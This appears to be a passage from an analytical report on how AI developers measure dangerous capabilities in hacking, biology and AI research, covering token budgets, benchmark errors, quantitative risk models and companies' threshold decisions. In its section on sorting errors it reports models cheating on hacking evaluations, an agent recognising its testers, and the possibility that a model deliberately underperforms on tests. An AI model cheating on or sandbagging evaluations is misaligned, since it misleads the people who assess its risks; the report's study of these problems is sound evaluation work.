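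Token budgets have an even larger effect on estimates of the length of task a model can complete. AISI finds that, with 2.5 million tokens, the strongest models can complete hacking tasks of about two hours 80% of the time. With 50 million tokens, they can complete tasks of about 14 hours at the same success rate. The earlier worked example of a safety buffer allowed a factor of 1.5 for weak elicitation. Allowing for this sevenfold increase instead would have lowered its alert threshold from 2.1 hours to less than half an hour.

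Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed budget understates progress as well as ability. For models from the past year, the trend in task length is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that estimated the doubling time for task length at the lower budget would test too rarely.

In a note on measuring model ability, METR (2026) suggests that a plain score is enough if extra spending barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure must account for spending. AISI wants evaluators to publish the full curve of scores against budgets. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. On a health benchmark, by contrast, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack.

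### Code that passes and code that people would use

Coding benchmarks matter to the thresholds for automated AI research because much of that research consists of writing and running software. Many of these benchmarks give the model a task from an existing project and count it as solved if the model's code passes a set of automated tests.

METR checked this kind of grading in 2025 with 18 tasks from open-source projects. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. When METR's researchers read a sample of its work, they found nothing that a project could merge into its main code without further changes. The core code often worked, but the agent had neglected things such as writing documentation and its own tests.

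In 2026, METR asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, so automatic grading overstated how much usable work the models produced. The size of the overstatement is uncertain because the models, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work in response to a reviewer's comments.

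In a randomised trial in early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR measured how AI tools affected the speed of working programmers. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought they had saved 20%.

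This result shows that neither benchmark scores nor users' impressions reliably indicated how much a model sped up skilled people. It doesn't directly contradict the benchmarks, which measure what a model can do alone on a well-defined task. The developers in the trial also knew their projects unusually well, so they had less to gain than a newcomer would.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. In February 2026, it estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks they most wanted AI to help with.

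Coding scores also depend on how many tokens the model can use. AISI found that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two coding benchmarks by about 25%. An automatic coding score can therefore overstate how much of a model's code people would use while understating how many tasks the model could solve with more tokens.

### Sorting the errors

| Source of error | Effect on the estimate of ability | What reduces it |
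|---|---|---|
| Missing hands-on work, defenders or reviewers | Too high | Trials that include them |
| Questions seen in training | Too high | New or private questions |
| Cheating | Too high | Reading records of the attempts |
| Few attempts or participants | Too high or too low | A larger sample |
| Small budgets, weak prompts or refusals | Too low | Better elicitation |
| Saturation | Too low for the strongest models | Longer and harder tasks |

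Contamination occurs when a model was trained on the test questions and can recall answers without working them out. In the written biology study, some participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. A company that trains a model on web text can include the same pages by accident. A model that can solve half of all new questions will score 60% on a 100-question test if it has memorized 20 of the answers. Private questions avoid this problem unless they leak.

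Cheating has a similar effect. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that gets the flag by an unintended route may lack the skill the task was meant to measure. It may also have shown a different skill that should worry the testers, so they need to check how it succeeded before they discount the result.

Refusals also lower some scores. In one of the biology tasks, Zhang and colleagues scored each refusal as zero. This is suitable for measuring what ordinary users would get from a model, but not for finding out what an attacker could extract.

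A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them. AISI's suite of short hacking tasks has only six that take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and Mythos Preview solved all six. AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens on this suite partly because success rates without it are too high to estimate the length of task a model can handle. The limit lets AISI compare new models with old ones, although AISI knows that the resulting scores understate what the models can do.

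AI agents can sometimes work out who is testing them, as one did in an experiment that AISI described in April 2026. A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly on it.

When a developer uses a test to rule out a capability, the main risk is errors that hide the model's ability. It matters less that the test leaves out hands-on steps, because a model that can't answer written questions about an experiment is unlikely to guide a beginner through it. That gap becomes the main problem when a developer wants to show that a model has reached a capability threshold.

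The same test can also overstate a model's capability in one way and understate it in another. The simulated network has no defenders, which makes models look stronger, and the models have a token limit, which makes them look weaker. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### Long projects, determined people and newer models

Trials with people avoid some of the errors in benchmarks, but they can still be easier in some ways than a real attack. Participants in the laboratory trial worked on separate tasks for eight weeks. They did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the steps into one project, and any of these could stop a real attacker.

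In other respects the trial was harder than a real project. The participants worked four hours a day for hourly pay, and they could not study the subject at home or ask anyone for help. A determined group could spend years on a project, learn to use the models well and recruit someone with experience. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. METR adds that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. It also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect of AI.

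Trials are also slow compared with the pace of model releases. A team of four took more than a year to prepare and run the laboratory trial, and companies released four new frontier models while it was under way. The newest models it tested are now more than a year old. Cost is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Developers can reuse a benchmark on every new model, but most biology benchmarks have become too easy for new models within months.

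METR's post proposes running such trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use at each release. If a trial found more uplift than the quick tests had suggested, the company could tighten its safeguards. This would not work for a model whose weights had been published, and it assumes that a few months of higher risk are tolerable.

Even running such trials regularly would leave out the people some threshold-setters worry about most. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-funded team with recent PhDs, and a trial with beginners gives little evidence about how much a model would help such a team. METR considers trials with experts feasible but much harder to run. There are fewer people to recruit, success is hard to define when nobody has done the work before, and research that could itself be dangerous needs closer supervision.

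## Risk models and expert estimates: does the capability imply the harm?

Even with a perfect capability test, researchers would still have to estimate how many attackers there are, how many of them get access to the model, how well their targets defend themselves and how much damage a successful attack does. Since 2025, a few groups have published numerical estimates of these factors, so readers can check what the estimates are based on.

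### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

The most detailed method comes from SaferAI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations, so they keep only a few that are common, plausible and likely to change with AI.

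They then split each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They break down the chance of success by the steps of the attack, such as getting into a network and moving between machines. They estimate a baseline from crime statistics and past cases, for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.

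Next they match each quantity to a benchmark and ask experts how it would change as models improve. A typical question is how likely a crime group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if a given task were the hardest its AI model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts discuss their answers and revise them. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a rough curve from benchmark score to each quantity.

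Finally, a computer draws a value for every quantity from one expert's ranges, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this many times with different draws and experts. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are.

An invented example shows why the split matters. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 10% of attempts succeed, and each success causes a $200,000 loss. The total yearly loss is $40 million. A model that raises the success rate to 15% raises the loss to $60 million. If it also attracts 50 more groups and lets every group make twice as many attempts, the loss is $180 million. A hacking test bears most directly on the success rate, which accounts for a factor of 1.5 in this example. The remaining factor of 3 comes from how criminals respond to the model.

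### Which scores count as evidence

Murray and colleagues call a measurement that feeds such an estimate a key risk indicator. It could come from a trial with human participants or from incident reports, but they mostly use benchmarks, which are cheap and work on every new model. A benchmark has to meet three criteria:

- It is unsaturated, so the best models still score well below the maximum.
- It is validated, meaning that other researchers accept it as a good measure.
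- It is relevant to the risk, with tasks that resemble what an attacker would have to do.

A benchmark can quickly stop meeting the first criterion. SaferAI's cyber models use Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 55%. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best models solved about 93%. Once a benchmark is saturated, the curve gives the same estimate for every later model, however much more capable it is.

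Murray and colleagues judge validation by citations and by whether a benchmark appears on influential leaderboards. Both show that researchers use the benchmark, which is weak evidence that its scores predict harm. Relevance matters most and is the hardest criterion to meet. SaferAI found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into handing over access, so it used hacking benchmarks to estimate how much AI helps with social engineering too.

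### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, which required up to 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates while playing five invented experts with different backgrounds.

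In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of the chance that each step succeeds were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of damage were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in places more than ten times as large.

The models suggest that the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses appeared to fall in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought early AI tools might mislead skilled attackers. But at least some of the apparent fall is a product of the method, because the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which removed some of the rare, very expensive outcomes and so lowered the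 average.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the model and that defenders do not adapt. Both assumptions raise the estimates, while other simplifications lower them. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average losses and may miss rare catastrophes. If testers had failed to bring out the models' full ability, the estimates for all nine scenarios would be too low.

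To test whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model. The expert who reviewed it objected to all three. This result is reassuring about the baseline, where experts can draw on past attacks, but less so about estimates of the effect of a model that nobody has used yet.

A better test would compare predictions with later events. One of SaferAI's models predicts that ransomware groups will attempt many more attacks once AI can solve all of BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. Its absence would show that something in the model is wrong, but if it did appear, AI might not be the cause, because other things about cybercrime change at the same time.

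### Vague baselines and linked steps

Krystal Jackson and colleagues at UC Berkeley also want to estimate harm this way. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, they criticise companies' cyber thresholds for relying on narrow scenarios or capability tests alone, with little evidence connecting them to real attacks.

Some company thresholds leave a lot for a modeller to fill in. Amazon's concerns help "beyond other publicly available research or tools", a baseline that rises whenever somebody publishes a better tool. Microsoft's refers to a "low- to medium-skilled actor", which could describe a teenager or a working programmer. Magic was more exact. An expert could put a probability on one of its examples, in which a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

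Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks, which SaferAI's models also use. These networks represent the links between events, which matter because steps in an attack often share a cause. Suppose an attack has two steps. Half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25% for the whole attack. The true figure is 41%, because most attackers who complete the first step are skilled.

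Analysts can also add new evidence to a network one piece at a time. In the Berkeley group's phishing example, the pieces include how convincing AI-written messages are, how well attackers can personalise them, how many they can send and how well countermeasures work. The group offers this as a method and does not propose a threshold. A network also requires a number wherever a company's wording is vague, so somebody has to decide who the attacker is and what tools the attacker already had.

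### A price for public access

Anterola and colleagues go as far as a dollar figure. They want minimum thresholds that apply to every company, so they translate the companies' different wordings into expected harm. For each type of attack,

expected harm = attempts per year × success rate × harm per success.

The harm AI adds is this figure with AI minus the same figure without it, summed over all types of attack. The baseline without AI starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, but most cybercrime is never reported to the FBI.

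They then estimate what Claude Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public service. They divide the $500 billion among ten types of crime, which the table combines into five groups.

| Type of crime | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by public access |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against small companies | $140 billion | $23.3 billion |
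| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations and software suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure and whole countries | $30 billion | about $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

Ransomware against large companies is an example of how they get from one column to the next. They assume that without AI there would be 50,000 attempts a year, that half would succeed, and that each success would cause $4 million of harm, for a total of $100 billion a year. They then assume that AI adds 10% more attempts, or 5,000, and that 60% of these succeed. The result is 3,000 more successful attacks and $12 billion more harm a year.

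The 60% is the share of attempts in which Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company network, which has no defenders. Anterola and colleagues get 8.4% when they instead multiply SaferAI's estimates for each step of a ransomware attack. They do not resolve the difference, and they use the higher figure.

The calculation also omits some of the harm that the formula includes, because it covers only the additional attempts. If the existing 50,000 attempts also succeeded 60% of the time, ransomware against large companies would cost another $20 billion a year.

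The paper acknowledges that it chose its own inputs. It picked the numbers for the ten types of crime so that the total would come to $500 billion. The table therefore cannot show which crimes do the most damage. The paper also gives single figures where SaferAI's method would give ranges.

### One model, five levels of harm

The calculation then applies a multiplier for how the developer releases the model. Public access has a multiplier of 1. Open weights have a multiplier of 2, because people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. For vetted access, the multiplier depends on the type of attacker: it is 0.001 for the least skilled, who would rarely pass an identity check, and 0.09 for state-backed groups, which can pose as legitimate customers.

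| Release of the same model | Added harm per year | If cybercrime costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
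| Inside the company only | Less than $0.01 billion | Less than $0.01 billion |

The model's capability is the same in every row, but the estimated harm varies by a factor of more than 10,000. To keep added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of what public access allows. That figure would be about 7% with the low estimate of cybercrime and about 0.7% with the high one.

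Anterola and colleagues present the 1.5% as a target for auditors and do not claim that any company meets it. An auditor would need to know how often false identities pass the checks, how often users get around the filters, and how easily thieves could take over an account or steal the weights. Companies publish little of this information. The multipliers are not based on measurements, so the table gives much stronger support to the claim that release matters than to the claim that vetting is sufficient.

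Vetting would also change who does the harm, because the checks mostly keep out low-skilled criminals. Attacks on large companies make up about a quarter of the added harm with public access and about half with vetted access.

Defences could change the result even more. The main calculation assumes that defenders get no benefit from AI. As a check, the paper also assumes that better defences cancel up to 75% of the added harm from the first two groups of crimes, which still leaves $30.7 billion. Neither calculation includes any reduction in existing crime from AI. If defenders used the same model to prevent 14% of the original $500 billion, they would cancel out all of the added harm. Nobody knows whether they would, and criminals may adopt new tools faster than a hospital or a small company can.

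The $1 billion limit also can't be compared directly with the $67.9 billion, because the limit comes from California's SB 53, which counts damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a total for a whole year. Most of that total consists of crimes such as account thefts, at about $10,000 each. On the paper's inputs, AI would add only about 0.003 successful attacks a year in the two categories where a typical success costs more than $1 billion. It would also add about one successful attack on a software supplier every three years, at an average cost of $500 million. Some of those could exceed the legal limit, but the calculation doesn't include how widely the damage varies, which is needed to estimate how many. A model could therefore add tens of billions of dollars of crime without causing a catastrophe as the law defines it.

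### A trigger that does not use the dollar figure

Anterola and colleagues do not base their lowest proposed threshold on this calculation. It would require stronger safeguards as soon as a model completed the whole simulated network once in a fixed number of attempts, each with 100 million tokens. No model had done this before 2026, so they see the first completion as a real change in ability. They also think companies would find it harder to dispute a line between no completions and one than a line at, say, 5%.

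Their dollar estimates would make a poor trigger anyway, because most of the estimated harm does not depend on the test result. A model that completes the simulated network in six of ten attempts adds an estimated $67.9 billion in harm. With no completions and the other inputs unchanged, the estimate is still $49.9 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the harm comes from fraud, simple malware and attacks on small companies, which the test was not meant to measure.

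The paper's simple rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, which a single completion always achieves. Whether a model triggers the rule therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would trigger it in about 10% of tests with ten attempts and about 63% of tests with 100. Fixing the number of attempts in advance prevents a developer from choosing a convenient one, but someone still has to justify it.

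For AI research, the paper drops expected harm, since there is no single path from faster research to a disaster. It instead proposes a threshold of five times the normal rate of progress, sustained for at least three months. By its calculation, Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the company's earlier rate.

### Why biology gets no number

The same formula works badly for biological weapons. There have been almost no sophisticated attacks in modern times, so there is little data for estimating how many people will try, how often they will succeed or how many victims to expect. Crime records will eventually show that a bad estimate about ransomware is wrong, but there may never be any evidence to test an estimate about a biological attack.

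Anterola and colleagues also find no test that meets all three criteria for an indicator and covers the whole path from planning to release. The Virology Capabilities Test is unsaturated and widely used, but it covers only part of the path. Company trials with human participants cover more of it, but outsiders can't repeat them.

Knowledge is only one of the obstacles. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of working out a sound plan and a 1% chance of completing all the physical work. The overall chance is 0.5%. Perfect advice from an AI model would at most double it to 1%. Laboratory automation could raise it further by making the physical work easier. The paper therefore suggests that a future threshold should depend on gains at the physical stages, perhaps a doubling of the estimated chance of success. Experts have not yet produced the stage-by-stage estimates that such a threshold would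 need.

### What forecasters expected

Even without records of attacks, researchers can ask people for their overall judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong tournament records. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose.

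The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points implies at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

Most participants thought AI would not reach that result, which they had treated as a dangerous level of ability, until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

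This does not mean the risk is now 1.5%. A forecaster who hears that AI has matched the virologists years early also learns that AI in general is advancing faster than expected, and may raise the estimate for that reason. The test result would then be a sign of higher risk but not the main cause of it.

A later survey supports this caution. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report on 77 people whom the same institute surveyed after o3 had reached the virologists' level on the test. Their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. It did not show the fivefold rise that the first panel had forecast if a model reached that level. The second panel was made up of different people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

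The second panel also predicted the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with beginners, in which 5.2% of the people with AI models completed the core tasks. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%, compared with 16% among the experienced forecasters. Experts had expected AI to pass the written test much later than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory.

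Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to estimate the risk if a future trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median rose only to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled the expected risk. That makes sense if much of the risk comes from laboratory accidents or skilled attackers, which beginners' success does not affect.

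In the first study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two measures were also in place. First, AI companies would keep their model weights private and protect their models against users who try to get around the safeguards. Second, the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. An AI developer controls only the first measure. Together, the two removed almost nine-tenths of the estimated increase in risk without changing what the model could do.

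### False precision

All these figures look far more exact than they are. Estimates from SaferAI's human and simulated experts sometimes differed more than tenfold. Anterola and colleagues give two estimates of the same success rate that differ sevenfold. In the second biology survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance of an outbreak at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least a 200-fold difference. The median of 0.3% hides that disagreement, and a company could quote whichever number suits its release plans.

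Supporters of these estimates reply that companies already make them without writing them down. A developer that releases a model has judged that the added harm is acceptable, and a policy that uses the word "significantly" relies on a guess about how much. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can show such a guess to be wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage doesn't rise, researchers know to revise it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) adds that the NRC uses expert estimates too, though it has far more past failures to learn from.

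The reply is right that writing estimates down is useful, but doing so does not make them accurate enough to decide a close case. Estimates are most useful when the conclusion would hold even if they contained large errors. For public access to Mythos Preview to add less than $1 billion of gross harm, every figure for additional attacks would have to be about 68 times too high. AI would then add about 0.3% to the number of phishing attempts, rather than the 20% the paper assumes, which seems too low for a tool that writes convincing messages in any language. The case for vetted access is much weaker, because its estimate of $0.32 billion would exceed the $1 billion limit if the multipliers were a little more than three times too low, and nobody has measured them.

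The numbers also show which measurements to make next. Running the simulated network another hundred times would reveal little about phishing, the largest source of estimated harm from public access. Measuring how often criminals get past identity checks could change the decision on whether to offer the model to vetted customers.

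## Case records in biology and AI research

Risk models estimate what a capability might lead to, while companies' records show what they did when a real model came close to a threshold. The most detailed records are system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe how they were tested, and Anthropic's risk reports, in which it assesses its models every three to six months. In biology, companies treated their uncertainty as a reason to act. In AI research, Anthropic rewrote its threshold just as it was becoming hard to show that its models were below the old one.

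### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which it had not applied to any earlier model. It had designed them for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had this capability, but had not found that it did.

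Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial, which Anthropic describes in the model's system card. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. The group with Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, averaged 42%. Sonnet 4 multiplied the average score by 1.70 and Opus 4 by 2.53.

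Anthropic derived two cut-offs from its analysis of the threat. Uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower cut-off, so a literal reading would have cleared it, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the cut-off.

That was the right decision, because the trial was far too small to tell 2.53 from 2.8. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points for both averages, so the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5, because the internet group scored 25% and even a group that wrote perfect plans would have scored only four times as high.

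The trial was also a weak proxy for a real attempt, as Anthropic acknowledged, because an attacker needs materials, persistence and practical skill as well as a plan. Every participant made at least one critical error. The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gave another reason to doubt that gains on written tasks carry over to practical work.

Anthropic ran several other tests, most of them with cut-offs.

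| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
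| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close on three |
| Getting DNA orders past screening | A workable design that passes | Not reached | Not reached |

These results are inconclusive. Opus 4 exceeded the cut-off on one virology task and on the Virology Capabilities Test, but the second result was weak evidence, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts on that test and Anthropic had released it without ASL-3. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who had no numerical cut-off to apply, questioned the models over three days and thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon.

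Anthropic treated Sonnet 4 more leniently than Opus 4 on one point. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores were between 50% and 80%, a range in which Anthropic's rules called for further evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was below 80% and, given its weaker results elsewhere, cleared it. The trial group for Sonnet 4 had also used an early version that was probably less capable than the released one. At least on these tasks, Anthropic seems to have asked whether Sonnet 4 was above the threshold, whereas for Opus 4 it asked whether it could show that the model was below it.

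The outcome therefore depended more on judgement than on any score. One internal team wrote up the evidence, another criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decision.

The decision was easier because the safeguards were ready. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing them for future models even though Sonnet 3.7 did not need them. The safeguards included filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related content and more than 100 security controls, such as limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights.

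### OpenAI and Google in the same summer

OpenAI took a similar position in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary rating.

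That month, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that uses extra computing time on hard problems, had reached its alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google thought the model had enough knowledge about some stages of some scenarios to justify the alert, but it did not conclude that the model had reached the critical level.

The three companies were similarly unsure whether their models had crossed the threshold, but only Google had a separate category for this, the alert threshold. An alert threshold lets a company say that a model is close to the critical level without implying that the model has reached it. OpenAI had no such category, so it used the label for models that had crossed the threshold and explained in the text that its model might not have.

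### The burden of proof

According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company's policy at the time required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under the second condition, a lack of evidence that the model had crossed the threshold was not enough to avoid the safeguards, because Anthropic had to show that it had not.

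Requiring developers to apply safeguards unless they can show that a model is below the threshold gives them a better reason to test well. If they had to apply safeguards only on evidence of danger, a short test with poor prompts would usually find none, and they could release the model. The same test can't show that the model is below the threshold, so a developer that wants to avoid costly safeguards has to invest in good tests.

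When developers allow for measurement error, a capability threshold no longer marks a fixed level of ability. In an invented example, two developers set a threshold at 60 points on the same scale. One can measure ability to within 20 points and the other to within 5, so the first has to add safeguards to any model that scores above 40, and the second only to models that score above 55. A model that scores 50 would get safeguards at the first company but not at the second. The gap between the threshold and the score that triggers safeguards works like a safety buffer, except that its size depends on the quality of the tests.

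The ratings also become harder to interpret, because a High rating may mean either that OpenAI found a dangerous ability or that its tests could no longer rule one out. We therefore can't tell from the number of High models how many could help a beginner. Once the safeguards are in place, a company has little reason to find out whether a model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic described ASL-3 as provisional for Opus 4 and kept the option of removing it if further testing showed it was unnecessary. By July 2026, its policy was to maintain or improve those protections against known chemical and biological weapons.

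This caution is practical for a company when the safeguards exist and block only a small share of its customers' requests. Anthropic's higher thresholds for AI research, however, required security measures it had not yet built, and possibly a pause.

### Tests that stopped ruling things out

Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research when it released Opus 4. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. A separate checkpoint covered software tasks that take people two to eight hours.

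In one checkpoint test, models had to write a program that removes near-duplicates from a file. Anthropic needed a success rate below 20% to rule out the ability, but Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, or 33%. Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out the ability. Opus 4 solved about 40% of a set of 42 harder programming problems, below the cut-off of 50%.

Anthropic tested for the entry-level threshold with small research projects like those its own staff work on. The cut-off was 0.6. Opus 4 scored 0.355, lower than the 0.440 scored by the older Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had mostly tuned the prompts for Sonnet 3.7 and suspected that this explained some of the difference. If so, part of Opus 4's apparent distance from the threshold came from weak elicitation. On other tasks, Opus 4 did much better than the older model. In its best attempt, it made one piece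 of code run about 73 times faster, compared with about 16 times for Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic also asked four of its technical staff, who had each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their own work, whether it could replace a junior researcher. None thought so. Ruling out this capability required fewer than half to say yes and a median estimated productivity gain below threefold. However, four people is a very small sample. If 40% of all staff would have said yes, a random group of four would still include none of them about 13% of the time.

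In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but warned that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than the company would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly stronger than Claude Opus 4.5. The policy required a similar document when a model crossed the threshold, so Anthropic did much of that work without declaring a crossing.

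METR reviewed the broader risk report that Anthropic published that month. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. For example, one respondent to the staff survey had never directly given the answer that the original report attributed to the group.

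### A higher threshold

Two weeks after its statement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which dropped the entry-level threshold for AI research. The only remaining threshold in the policy for AI research was the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic had previously used that description for the higher of its two levels.

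The timing looks bad, because Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold when it was finding it hard to show that its models were below it. In mitigation, Anthropic had already said publicly that showing this was getting harder, and the new policy added a separate threshold for sabotage by AI systems, one of the dangers the old threshold was meant to catch. But no threshold now required Anthropic to say whether Claude could replace a junior researcher.

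In April, Anthropic clarified that "doubling" referred to AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. Productivity could double well before progress does, because faster researchers may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

One of the two ways to meet Anthropic's current threshold is for automation to have plausibly doubled the pace of progress. To judge whether it has, Anthropic can observe how fast its models are improving, but it has to estimate how fast they would have improved without AI and how much of the difference comes from automation instead of more staff or computing power.

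Measurement error can make it unclear whether progress has accelerated enough to cross a threshold. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year and has risen by 9 in the past six months, which is 1.8 times the old pace. If the six-month gain could be off by 2 points in either direction, the true multiple is anywhere from 1.4 to 2.2. Another year of data would narrow the range, but the threshold is meant to detect acceleration sooner than that.

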